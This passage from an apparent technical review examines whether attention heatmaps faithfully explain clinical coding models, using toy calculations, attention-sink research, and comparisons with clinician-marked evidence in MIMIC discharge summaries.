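The leave-one-out formula follows in a few steps from the weighted sum of the token scores:

S = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

Removing token t takes αₜsₜ out of this sum. The remaining weights total 1 − αₜ, so they have to be divided by that amount to sum to 1 again:

S′ = (S − αₜsₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

Subtracting the original S gives the change:

S′ − S = (S − αₜsₜ − S + αₜS) / (1 − αₜ) = αₜ(S − sₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

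The change is zero if sₜ equals S, as it does for the full stop.

The change can also be written more simply as αₜ(S′ − sₜ), where S′ is the average score of all the other tokens. A token's effect is its weight αₜ times the gap between its own score sₜ and that average. For "metformin", the change is 0.30 × (1.5 − 4) = −0.75, but a heatmap shows only the weight of 0.30 and not the gap of 2.5.

A strongly highlighted word can have little effect when the note repeats its evidence. If the other heavily weighted words support diabetes as strongly as "metformin" does, removing "metformin" shifts its weight to them and barely changes the prediction. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this kind of compensation attention self-repair and identifies it as a cause of gradients cancelling out. Gradient scores can therefore miss such words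 too.

A confident prediction also makes a word's effect on the probability look small, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. In the toy example, a shift of −0.75 in the sigmoid's input lowers the probability from 0.905 to 0.818. If the offset b were 3.75 instead of zero, the same shift would lower it only from 0.998 to 0.995.

### Hidden states that resemble one another

If every token in the note scored 2.25, any set of attention weights would give the same prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that LSTMs come close to this situation. They measure it with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean h̄ of all n hidden states:

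conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

A conicity of 1 means all the hidden states point in the same direction. The LSTM had a conicity of 0.61 on the MIMIC diabetes notes and 0.46 on the anaemia notes, compared with 0.02 for randomly oriented vectors.

These hidden states are much more alike than expected by chance, but far from interchangeable. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine over all pairs equals the square of the conicity, so the average is 0.37 for diabetes and 0.21 for anaemia. Conicity also measures similarity across all directions in the vector space, while the classifier responds only to differences along β. Two hidden states can therefore be very similar overall and still have different scores.

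The diabetes results don't fit this explanation well. Diabetes has the higher conicity of the two clinical tasks, yet changing the weights mattered most in its positive notes. This may be because a few mentions of insulin can have distinctive hidden states without affecting an average over about 1,900 positions. Conicity probably explains why shuffling the weights makes little difference in many notes, but it can't be used to identify the notes where a highlight matters.

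### Weights apply to positions

The software colours the word printed at position i, but the weight αᵢ multiplies a hidden state that may contain mostly other words. A simplified encoder makes the difference explicit. Suppose each hidden state is a fixed mixture of word vectors, with mᵢⱼ as the share of word j in the hidden state at position i. The averaged vector is then

v = Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ xⱼ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ αᵢ mᵢⱼ) xⱼ

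so the weight that word j really gets is Σᵢ αᵢ mᵢⱼ. If the full stop's hidden state were 80% "metformin" and 20% full stop, and the other tokens kept their own vectors, "metformin" would have a weight of 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.62. The full stop would have 0.08. The heatmap would still show 0.30 and 0.40.

Real encoders are not linear, so no such fixed shares exist, but the displacement does occur. Serrano and Smith cite work on machine translation in which recurrent encoders shifted information between neighbouring words, and the attention weights then pointed one word away from the correct one. A one-word error would matter little to a hospital coder, but a transformer can move information to any position in the same segment of the note.

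### Special tokens in a coding model

Edin and colleagues found signs of this in their modified PLM-ICD. They trained the model with ten random seeds and compared its highlights in 61 discharge summaries with evidence spans, the text that annotators had marked as support for each code. The attention heatmaps often gave high importance to special tokens, which contain no letters or digits, such as an opening bracket, an asterisk or the tokeniser's marker for a line break. In MIMIC, many of the brackets and asterisks probably come from the placeholders that replace patients' names. Special tokens made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the evidence spans.

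Edin and colleagues report that heatmap quality varied about three times as much between random seeds for attention as for gradient-based scores. The F1 for overlap with the evidence spans had a standard deviation of 5.4 points for attention, 3.2 for integrated gradients and 1.2 for the gradient multiplied by the input. The same architecture's F1 for predicting the codes had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so prediction scores don't reveal this variation. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already seen attention weights change with the seed in LSTMs. Two seeds can also have the same overlap while highlighting different words, so the spread in F1 may understate how much the heatmaps differ.

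Seeds with more special tokens among the five most attended tokens had heatmaps that overlapped less with evidence spans and scored lower on comprehensiveness. Both correlations were strong, but each rests on only ten models. For the gradient multiplied by the input, overlap had a moderate negative correlation with the share of special tokens, and comprehensiveness showed no such pattern.

Edin and colleagues then set the importance scores of all special tokens to zero. The F1 score rose from 36.5 to 40.2 for attention, but only from 31.6 to 31.7 for the gradient multiplied by the input. The standard deviation for attention fell from 5.4 to 3.9, so special tokens accounted for roughly half of the variance between seeds.

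Filtering out punctuation changes only what the user sees. The model still gives the same weight to the hidden states at those positions, so the cleaned heatmap looks more sensible to a coder but omits part of what the attention layer averaged. Developers should therefore not present the higher F1 as a gain in faithfulness.

### Whether punctuation stores information

Edin and colleagues hypothesize that this pattern arises because the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at uninformative tokens, and the final attention layer then reads it from there. Training rewards correct codes but does not control where the encoder stores this information, so the location could differ between random seeds.

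The low comprehensiveness scores can't confirm or rule this out, because Edin and colleagues masked the tokens before the encoder read the note. An encoder that can store a sentence's content at a full stop might store it just as well at the mask that replaces the full stop. The prediction would then hardly change, even if it depended on the content stored at that position.

Experiments on language models show that punctuation can hold such information. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by setting hidden states to zero. In layers 7 to 11, the model still answered questions well when it kept only the states at full stops and question marks, and its performance collapsed when only those states were set to zero. The result did not fully hold in other models. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers, but it was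 not both sufficient and necessary in any layer.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowers language models' performance. This is weaker evidence that models store information in these tokens, because the deletion also makes the text harder to understand.

Full stops are particularly useful in GPT-2 because it processes text from left to right, so the full stop is the first position that can draw on the whole sentence. PLM-ICD's encoder processes text in both directions, so any position in a segment can draw on the rest of that segment. The hypothesis is plausible for coding models, but the experiments on GPT-2 don't establish it.

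Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTMs gave punctuation 28.6% of their attention on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, although punctuation made up only about 11% of the tokens in each. They suspect that each hidden state summarises the context instead of representing the word at its position.

### Attention has no sign

Softmax produces only positive weights, so the heatmap uses the same colour for words that lower a prediction as for words that raise it. In the toy note, "pain" counts against diabetes, but the heatmap colours it like weak evidence for diabetes.

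In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the most highlighted token lowers the probability of the predicted class. They removed that token and, for attention, counted a violation if the probability rose, since removing the supposed main reason for a prediction should not make the model more confident in it. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token. They also tested attention weights multiplied by their gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each weight), and then tried the gradient's size and sign separately. The table gives the share of violations.

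| Importance score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be able to represent the direction of an effect. The table supports this only in part. Multiplying the scores by the size of the gradient leaves them all positive, yet it reduces violations at least as much as adding the sign does. Many violations therefore seem to come from top tokens with almost no effect, because a tiny change can go either way and the test counts a rise of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.3.

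Ordinary deletion scores don't reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were similar for texts with and without violations. On two models that answer questions about images, attention had a violation rate of around 40% but still scored well on sufficiency. None of their data was clinical, so the violation rate for medical codes could be quite different.

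### Negated findings

Discharge summaries often mention findings that the patient does not have, as in "denies chest pain" or "no evidence of pneumonia". Suppose two models produce identical heatmaps for the second phrase, with 0.6 of the attention on "pneumonia", and both give every other token a score of zero. The first model has learned to handle negation and gives "pneumonia" a score of −3, so its predicted probability of pneumonia is 0.14. The second does not account for the "no" and gives the word a score of +3, so its predicted probability is 0.86.

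A coder who sees the second model's prediction can read the highlighted phrase and reject the code. Highlights are harder to interpret when a note first rules out pneumonia and later records that the patient developed it. A model may highlight both mentions, but the colours don't show whether the first one counted for or against the diagnosis. With label-wise attention, the same word may also count against one diagnosis and support another.

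Checking whether the word "no" is highlighted doesn't help much. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) traced negation through CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Information about the negation moved from its own position to later ones, mainly in the fourth layer of the text encoder. Some attention heads focused on the negating word, but the strength of that focus barely correlated with the model's classification score. If clinical encoders work similarly, "no" could be pale in the final heatmap even though the model used it.

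A gradient score taken at the input avoids this difficulty because it follows the word's effect through every later position. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) used one on a chest X-ray model with a negated prompt about fluid around the lungs. The negating word had a relative score of 0.107, which the paper reports as a sign of poor sensitivity to negation. Further training raised it to 0.127 at most. If these scores are shares of a total, whether 0.107 is low depends on the length of the prompt, since an even split over nine tokens would give each 0.111.

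### Large weights on short vectors

Inside a transformer, each attention head multiplies the weight αⱼ by a transformed version of the vector at position j, usually called the value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product:

‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

where f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector and the double bars stand for its length, or norm. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the result than one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1.

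In a test on 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT, the Google transformer on which ClinicalBERT is built, gave large attention weights to full stops, commas and the markers it adds to its input, but these generally made small contributions. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean. For the marker that separates passages, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. The correlation for ordinary words was only −0.06, so ignoring vector length is most misleading for punctuation and markers.

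In BERT, rarer words also had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. In a clinical note, "patient" and "endocarditis" could therefore have the same colour even though "endocarditis" contributes more.

Length is still incomplete because vectors can point in opposite directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction and define the contribution of token j to a head's output o as

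cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, f(xⱼ))

These contributions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means the token opposes the output. In the toy model, where each vector reduces to a single score, the formula becomes αⱼsⱼ / S. It gives "metformin" 0.53, the full stop 0.40, "takes" 0.13, "pain" −0.04 and "denies" −0.02. This order is more sensible than the heatmap's, and the negative signs mark the words that count against diabetes. The full stop still has a large contribution, although deleting it changes nothing, because a token's share of the total doesn't measure the effect of removing it.

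Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures for ranking tokens on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention was the least faithful measure. Adding vector length helped, and adding direction helped most. This is recent evidence against relying on raw attention weights in transformers, but it concerns attention inside the network and general text. PLM-ICD's heatmap comes from a separate final layer.

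### Attention sinks

The mismatch between weight and content is most extreme at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. BERT also has sinks, usually at the markers added to its input and at punctuation.

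Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even if nothing in the text is relevant to that head. A common explanation is that the surplus weight goes to a token with a short value vector because that token adds little to the result. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector of this token, called the sink, was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head.

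Ignoring the first token doesn't remove every sink. According to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), some larger models develop further sinks in the middle of a text, at tokens that behave normally in the earlier layers. Not every sink has little effect, since one with a long value vector can dominate a head's output (*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026).

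Even an empty vector can affect a prediction. If the full stop in the toy note scored zero, its weight of 0.40 would still dilute the contributions of the other tokens, giving a weighted sum of 1.35 and a probability of 0.794. Deleting the full stop would raise these to 2.25 and 0.905. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a related effect in LLaMA, where the sink's vector points slightly against those of the other tokens and helps to cancel the combined effect of many small weights. As they shrank this vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse. A sink can therefore matter to the computation without being a reason for any particular prediction.

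Sinks also suggest an alternative to the storage hypothesis for PLM-ICD. In the version that Edin and colleagues tested, layer normalisation rescales the label-wise average to a standard size, which cancels any dilution. A special token with an almost empty vector could therefore take a large share of the attention without changing the predicted code. Training would then put little pressure on the size of that share, so it could vary between random seeds. If the encoder instead stores information at special tokens, their vectors should be substantial, and setting their attention weights to zero after encoding should change the prediction.

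## Comparing highlights with the evidence clinicians mark

Another common check compares the highlighted words with the evidence that people mark in the same note. An annotator reads the note together with its codes and marks the evidence spans for each code, and the researcher measures how much the highlights overlap with those spans. Heatmaps that favour punctuation do badly on this check because no clinician would mark a full stop as evidence of diabetes. The overlap score measures plausibility, but it does not show how the prediction would change without the highlighted words, because the check is done without changing the note or rerunning the model.

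### Scoring the overlap

Attention gives every token a weight, but an annotator either marks a token or doesn't. The researcher therefore has to turn the weights into a selection, for example by keeping the top 200 tokens or every token above a threshold. If S is the set of selected tokens and E is the set of tokens in the evidence spans, then

precision = |S ∩ E| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ E| / |E|

F1 = 2 |S ∩ E| / (|S| + |E|)

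where the bars count tokens and S ∩ E contains the tokens in both sets. Precision is the share of the selected tokens that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of the marked tokens that the selection includes. F1 is high only if both are high.

In the five-token note, attention ranks the tokens in this order: full stop, "metformin", "takes", "pain", "denies". Suppose one annotator marks only "metformin" as evidence of diabetes and another marks "takes metformin".

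| Tokens selected | F1 if the annotator marked "metformin" | F1 if the annotator marked "takes metformin" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The same heatmap can score anywhere from 0 to 0.80, depending on the cut-off and whether the annotator marked the verb, even though both annotators chose reasonable evidence.

Span scores are stricter because a selected span has to start and end exactly where the marked span does. When the selection contains "metformin" and the full stop next to it, they form a single span that neither annotator marked. The span F1 for this note is 0 at every cut-off.

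Researchers can also ignore where in the note a token appears. Suppose a note mentions hypertension three times, the annotator marks only the first mention and the heatmap colours all three. If each mention is scored separately, precision is one third and F1 is 0.5. A position-independent score counts the word once and gives an F1 of 1. This is a fairer score, but it also counts a match when the annotator marks a phrase containing "of" and the heatmap colours an "of" elsewhere in the note.

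### How the cut-off limits the score

The overlap can never be larger than the marked text, so even a selection that includes all of it has an F1 of only

2|E| / (|S| + |E|)

If an annotator marks 13 tokens for a code and the heatmap selects 200, F1 can't exceed 26/213, or about 12%.

Li and colleagues scored PLM-ICD's attention at several cut-offs, using only the 50 most common codes. The position-independent F1 was 12.2% with 50 tokens selected, 8.3% with 100, and 5.6% with 200. Between 50 and 200 tokens, recall rose from 43.8% to 59.9%, but precision fell from 7.1% to 2.9%. The attention weights were the same throughout, so F1 more than halved only because the researchers counted more tokens.

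A fixed number also ignores differences between codes. One word may be enough to support a code for high blood pressure, while the evidence for another code may be spread over several sentences. Edin and colleagues instead used a threshold on the importance score, so the number of highlighted tokens could vary from code to code. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of 60 validation notes. But an explanation is empty when no token reaches the threshold, which happened for 21.1% of the attention explanations from the ordinary version of their model.

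### Two sets of marked discharge summaries

In 2023, Hua Cheng and others released MDACE, which adds evidence spans to discharge summaries from 302 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. Li and colleagues built the second set, RD-IV-10, from 150 summaries in MIMIC-IV. Li and colleagues' figures for MDACE cover 354 documents because 52 summaries appear a second time with a different set of codes.

| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
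|---|---|---|
| Documents | 354 | 150 |
| Evidence spans | 4,992 | 5,391 |
| Codes per document | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Spans per document | 14.1 | 35.9 |
| Tokens per span | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Average overlap with the original codes | 37% | 93% |

MDACE has little more than one marked span per code. Edin and colleagues point out that if a summary mentions hypertension several times, the annotator may have marked only the first mention. In one summary, the only marked evidence for long-term use of drugs against blood clots is "plavix 75mg" in the list of medications on admission. A heatmap that highlighted clopidogrel, the same drug, in the discharge list would lose precision. One mention is enough for a coder to verify a code, but it is a poor standard for a heatmap, which may correctly show that the model used the others.

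The codes in MDACE also differ from those in the original record. The annotators recoded each stay from scratch in ICD-10, and software converted their codes to ICD-9. As a result, 725 of the 1,281 codes originally assigned to these stays don't appear in MDACE, and 40 codes are new. Li and colleagues found that 78.0% of PLM-ICD's eight most probable codes for these stays matched the original codes, but only 55.3% matched the MDACE codes. A model trained on the original codes may therefore be tested on its highlights for codes it wouldn't have predicted.

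For RD-IV-10, the annotators received the codes already in the record and had to mark all the text that supported each one. They found no support for about 8% of the codes, which Li and colleagues attribute mostly to errors by the original coders. The most common unsupported code is for past smoking, so some coders may have relied on another part of the record.

RD-IV-10 is better suited to testing heatmaps, but it depends heavily on one person's judgement. An annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine marked all 150 summaries, and a checker with a master's degree then marked some of the codes in 13 of them. Their token F1 was 53.3% and their span F1 was 31.6%. The checker marked about 80% of the tokens that the main annotator had marked, but the main annotator had marked only 44% of the checker's. Much of what the checker considered evidence is therefore missing from the dataset's annotations,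 and a heatmap that highlights it gets a lower precision score.

Some of the disagreement is trivial. One published comparison counts "MRSA UTI" with and without a trailing space as a mismatch, and another counts "rib fractures" and "Right-sided rib fractures" as one. Some of the marked evidence is also medically doubtful. For the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, such as warfarin, it includes aspirin and Plavix. These are antiplatelet drugs, which are a different class, so a model that correctly ignored them would have lower recall.

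### Attention highlights from three coding models

Li and colleagues compared attention from CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD with the marks in 64 of the 150 summaries. They chose these 64 because another project had already linked medical terms in them to standard concepts, which provided a simple baseline. They also gave language models the note, a single code and its official description, and asked for the spans that supported the code. The table gives position-independent token results, in per cent except for the first column.

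| Source of the highlights | Tokens selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML attention | 114,766 | 3.5 | 43.0 | 6.5 |
| LAAT attention | 121,292 | 3.9 | 50.4 | 7.2 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 120,777 | 4.8 | 56.4 | 8.8 |
| Linked medical terms | 4,292 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 20,708 | 24.4 | 62.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 18,935 | 26.7 | 61.9 | 37.3 |

Li and colleagues label the attention rows as the top 200 tokens, but the counts in those rows match the ones they list for the top 10% of each note. Their counts for 200 tokens give F1 scores of 5.9% for CAML, 6.4% for LAAT and 8.5% for PLM-ICD, so the F1 scores for attention stay below 10% with either set of counts. They conclude that the models' highlights do not align with human explanations.

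The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the top 10% of tokens is far too much text to show a coder. PLM-ICD's selection includes 56.4% of the marked tokens, not far below Gemini's 61.9%. The gap in F1 is mostly due to precision, since PLM-ICD's selection is more than six times as large. With that many tokens, its F1 could not have exceeded about 16% even if it had included every marked token. The large selection also partly explains the high recall, because a longer list of words is more likely to include the common ones. Like the deletion tests on these models, the results give little information about the dozen darkest words.

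The comparison with Gemini is also uneven, because Gemini received the correct code and only had to find text for it. The coding models select different numbers of tokens at the same cut-off, probably because Li and colleagues scored each model on the codes it predicted. If so, every highlight for a wrongly predicted code counts as an error, and the score partly measures coding accuracy.

The scores that take position into account are even lower, at 3.1% for CAML, 5.0% for LAAT and 4.3% for PLM-ICD, but they seem unreliable. When PLM-ICD's selection grows from 40% to 60% of the note, the number of matching tokens falls from 4,256 to 4,015, which should be impossible because the larger selection contains the smaller one. An error in aligning the highlights with the marks would explain the drop, so the position-independent scores are safer to use.

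Gemini's score also depends on how well it imitates the annotators. When Li and colleagues added evidence from five annotated notes to the prompt, its F1 for the hypertension code rose from 32.2% to 66.4%. The examples, such as "HTN" and "Essential hypertension", probably showed Gemini how much text the annotators tended to mark, since they could hardly have taught it what hypertension is.

### Why the score on MDACE is four times as high

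Edin and colleagues report a token F1 of 36.6% for attention on MDACE, while Li and colleagues report 8.8% for PLM-ICD on RD-IV-10. Although both models are versions of PLM-ICD, the difference between these scores doesn't show that one study had a much better heatmap.

The cut-off alone could explain most of the gap. Edin and colleagues tuned theirs to maximise F1, whereas Li and colleagues selected a fixed share of each note. Codes in MDACE have about 2.6 marked tokens on average. If Edin and colleagues had selected 200 tokens for such a code, F1 could not have exceeded 2.6%, however good the heatmap was.

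The datasets also differ, since RD-IV-10 has longer spans and marks repeated mentions, while MDACE often marks a single short phrase. Edin and colleagues also trained their model on MDACE's training notes and the codes assigned to them, so it had seen examples of how the MDACE annotators assign codes. Their score is an average over ten seeds of their modified PLM-ICD, while Li and colleagues trained the original design once.

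The scoring rules also differ. Li and colleagues ignored position when calculating their 8.8%, whereas Edin and colleagues judged each token at its position in the note. This should favour Li and colleagues' score, so it can't explain why theirs is lower. A proper comparison of the two heatmaps would require scoring both models on the same notes and codes, with cut-offs tuned in the same way.

Edin and colleagues' other measures better show what a coder would see. On average, 28.8% of the five tokens with the most attention were in the marked evidence, and these five tokens covered 40.3% of it. At the tuned threshold, 53.2% of the evidence spans contained at least one highlighted token. A coder who looked only at the highlights would therefore miss nearly half of the spans. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the heatmap could have highlighted another mention that nobody marked.

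*Attention-Based Explanation in a Deep Learning Model For Classifying Radiology Reports* (Putelli, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same kind of comparison outside MIMIC, between attention highlights on reports from an Italian hospital and annotations by experts. It describes attention weights as representing each word's contribution to the prediction, but a comparison with annotations can't test this because it doesn't measure the prediction.

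### Asking clinicians to rate the highlights

Clinicians can judge whether the highlighted text supports the code, instead of marking evidence in advance. This avoids penalising a highlight just because an annotator marked a different mention, but clinicians see only what the method selected and may not notice what it left out.

Mullenbach and colleagues evaluated CAML's highlights by asking one physician to review snippets from different methods for 100 predicted codes. Each snippet contained the four words a method ranked as most important, plus five words of context on either side. The physician chose every snippet that adequately explained the code. Some of these choices may have depended on the context, which made up ten of the 14 words in a snippet.

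Text matching did about as well as CAML. The other two baselines were trained models without attention. CAML produced 46 informative snippets, 22 of them highly informative, compared with 41 and 18 for logistic regression on word counts and 36 and 13 for a plain convolutional network. With a single rater and 100 codes, CAML's five-point lead over logistic regression is too small to show that attention gives better highlights. The physician also rejected more than half of CAML's snippets.

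Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to reproduce these ratings. They obtained the physician's original annotations, but the record of which method produced which snippet was lost, so they retrained or rebuilt the methods and matched each one to the snippet it scored highest. One example was ambiguous, which left 99 examples.

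| Method | Informative snippets as published (of 100) | As reconstructed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| CAML attention | 46 | 54 |
| Match with the code's description | 48 | 48 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 36 | 46 |

Attention and text matching swap places in the ranking, and the convolutional network gains ten snippets. The reconstruction is imperfect, since in six cases more methods selected a snippet than had originally produced it. But if retraining the methods can change their order, the original ranking deserves little weight.

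Wood-Doughty and colleagues then proposed generating explanations from a linear model trained to copy the predictions of a CAML variant. They had no physician to rate the new snippets, so they trained a classifier on the old ratings as a substitute. It rated the linear model's snippet informative in 65 of 99 cases and the variant's attention snippet informative in 48. However, the classifier agreed with the physician only 67.2% of the time, and always answering "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time. When they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the linear model and 34 to 52 for attention.

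A similar idea did less well with human raters. In 2022, Byung-Hak Kim and others asked whether explanations could give human coders useful references in the notes. The explanations came from a linear model trained to imitate a more complex one. Li and colleagues report that raters judged each explanation of a predicted code as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. According to Edin and colleagues, the explanations were no better than attention. This is another reason to doubt the 65 out of 99, which came from a classifier, not a person.

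Experts have also assessed highlights from models that predict future outcomes. Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, built a model with attention that predicts sepsis and death, and concluded from domain experts' evaluations that its rationales are informative. Such evaluations are harder to interpret than those for coding. The outcome has not happened when the note is written, so an expert can only judge whether the highlighted words describe a recognised risk.

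### What agreement and disagreement can mean

High agreement with clinicians doesn't show that the model used the highlighted words. Gemini's spans had the highest F1 in Li and colleagues' comparison, but Gemini chose them without access to CAML, LAAT or PLM-ICD. Those spans would be very useful to a coder checking a code, but they could not explain why any of the three models predicted it.

Edin and colleagues argue that when a model assigns the wrong code or relies on irrelevant words, an explanation can look convincing only by leaving out what the model actually did. Researchers who choose explanation methods by their overlap with human marks may therefore favour methods that hide the model's mistakes.

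A heatmap can also score badly because it accurately shows what the model relied on. Suppose a model has learned that patients with endocarditis usually go home with six weeks of intravenous antibiotics, and it assigns code 421.0 whenever a note mentions such a course. A faithful heatmap would highlight "six weeks" and the name of the antibiotic. The annotator would mark "endocarditis" instead, so F1 would be zero. The heatmap correctly reveals the model's mistake, which is to rely on a treatment that other infections can also need. Changing the heatmap to highlight "endocarditis" would raise the score and hide that mistake.

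A low score can also come from a misleading heatmap. If PLM-ICD bases a code on "endocarditis" but its attention layer reads that information from a nearby bracket, the heatmap highlights the bracket even though the model used good evidence. Overlap with clinicians' marks is also low when the model uses poor evidence, so you can't tell from the score whether to repair the model or the heatmap.

Li and colleagues describe PLM-ICD's highlights in one note as randomly distributed, but deleting the model's top 200 tokens roughly halves its precision on the full code set. The model might depend on words that no clinician would mark, or the loss could come entirely from tokens the annotator did mark, since the top 200 include more than half of them. Deleting only the highlighted words that the annotator left unmarked would help distinguish these explanations.

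Researchers could also delete the marked evidence. If a code's probability hardly changes, the model probably doesn't need that text and a heatmap that doesn't highlight it may be right, but if the probability falls sharply, such a heatmap has missed words that matter to the prediction. RD-IV-10 suits this test better than MDACE because RD-IV-10's annotators tried to mark every mention. In MDACE, deleting the marked evidence could often leave another mention of the same diagnosis for the model to use.

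## What goes wrong when a heatmap is read as clinical reasoning

A reader can draw false conclusions from a heatmap even when it does well on all the earlier tests. Deleting its darkest words may change the prediction sharply, and a clinician may have marked the same words as evidence, but the tests don't establish why a word predicts an outcome or how the model combined it with other words.

### Words that predict an outcome without causing it

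In the five-token note, the word "metformin" affects the predicted probability of diabetes. But patients take metformin because they have diabetes, and stopping the drug would not cure them. This hardly matters to a hospital coder, who only needs a sign of the diagnosis, but it matters much more in forecasting, where a clinician may look to the highlighted words for something to change.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a referral to palliative care, and 80 of those 100 die within a year. Of the other 900, 90 die. A model that predicts death within a year from the referral alone would give a referred patient a probability of 0.80, which would fall to 0.10 if someone deleted the referral from the note. The deletion test correctly shows that the model relies on the referral, which changes the prediction by 0.70. But cancelling the referral would not prevent any deaths, because doctors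 made it for patients who were already dying. Similarly, doctors give stronger antibiotics to sicker patients, so the name of such a drug can raise the predicted risk of death even if the drug lowers the real risk.

How staff document care can also predict outcomes. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues applied SHAP and other explanation methods to models of structured hospital records. One model predicted whether an adult patient would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. Its top five features included the number of vital signs staff had recorded, which the researchers read as a sign that the patient was already getting more care. In a model of children's readmissions, SHAP ranked the number of different pathology tests second. Nurses probably measure more often when they are worried, so an alert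 that relies on these counts may flag a patient staff are already watching. Notes contain similar signs, such as a run of short entries during one night.

Brankovic and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, which rewards a model only for reducing its errors. When two inputs occur together, different models may rely on different ones. If most notes that mention swollen legs also mention furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, a model can predict heart failure from the drug alone. A reader therefore can't tell from a pale "swelling" in the model's heatmap how much swelling matters in heart failure.

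### How the model combined the findings

Doctors diagnose endocarditis from a combination of findings, such as bacteria in the blood and a new heart murmur. Two models might both give a patient with these two findings a probability of 0.9, and each might put half of its attention on each finding. With only one of the findings, the first model would give 0.5 and the second 0.1. If the laboratory then reports that the blood sample was contaminated, the clinician needs to know how strong the case for endocarditis still is. The two heatmaps are identical, so they can't show whether the probability would fall to 0.5 or 0.1, but rerunning each model without the blood result would.

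In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument about medical images. A heatmap can mark the part of a chest X-ray that affected a model's prediction, but that part contains many features, and the clinician has to guess which one the model used. People tend to assume it was the one they would have used. The three recommend thorough validation of models as a better safeguard than explanations of single predictions. A highlighted word is more specific than a patch of an X-ray, but the reader still has to guess how the model used it.

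Diagnosis involves ruling out alternatives, but attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a diagnosis. A heatmap for one diagnosis code also doesn't show how the word affects the others. In label-wise attention, the weights for each code sum to 1 separately, so "breathless" can have a weight of 0.3 for both heart failure and pneumonia even if it makes one of them much more probable and barely affects the other.

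Sometimes part of the calculation takes place outside the note. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, built a coding system for Chinese hospitals with a heatmap drawn from label-wise attention. The system also finds the three most similar records that coders have already checked, and mixes their codes into its prediction:

p = 0.7 × p(from the note) + 0.3 × p(from similar records)

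If the note alone gives a code a probability of 0.4 and all three similar patients have the code, the result is 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would suggest the code only because of other patients' records, and no highlight in this patient's note could show that. But the interface displays the similar records, so a careful coder could work it out.

### Findings that are missing from the note

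A finding missing from the note has no attention weight, but its absence can still affect the prediction. Doctors prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, as well as for diabetes. Suppose the five-token note had a sixth token naming this syndrome, with a score of −6 and 0.20 of the attention, and the other tokens shared the remaining 0.80 in the same proportions as before. The weighted sum would be 0.80 × 2.25 − 0.20 × 6 = 0.60, and the probability of diabetes would fall from 0.905 to 0.646.

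The original prediction therefore depended heavily on the absence of a word. A deletion test can't detect this because the word isn't there to delete. A researcher could insert the missing finding and rerun the model, but would first have to think of testing that finding.

A doctor who reads a note about chest pain may notice that it gives no result for troponin, the blood test for heart muscle damage. Perhaps nobody ordered the test, or the result is in another document. Either way, the missing result is a reason to look further. A reader who goes from one highlighted word to the next on a heatmap is likely to miss it.

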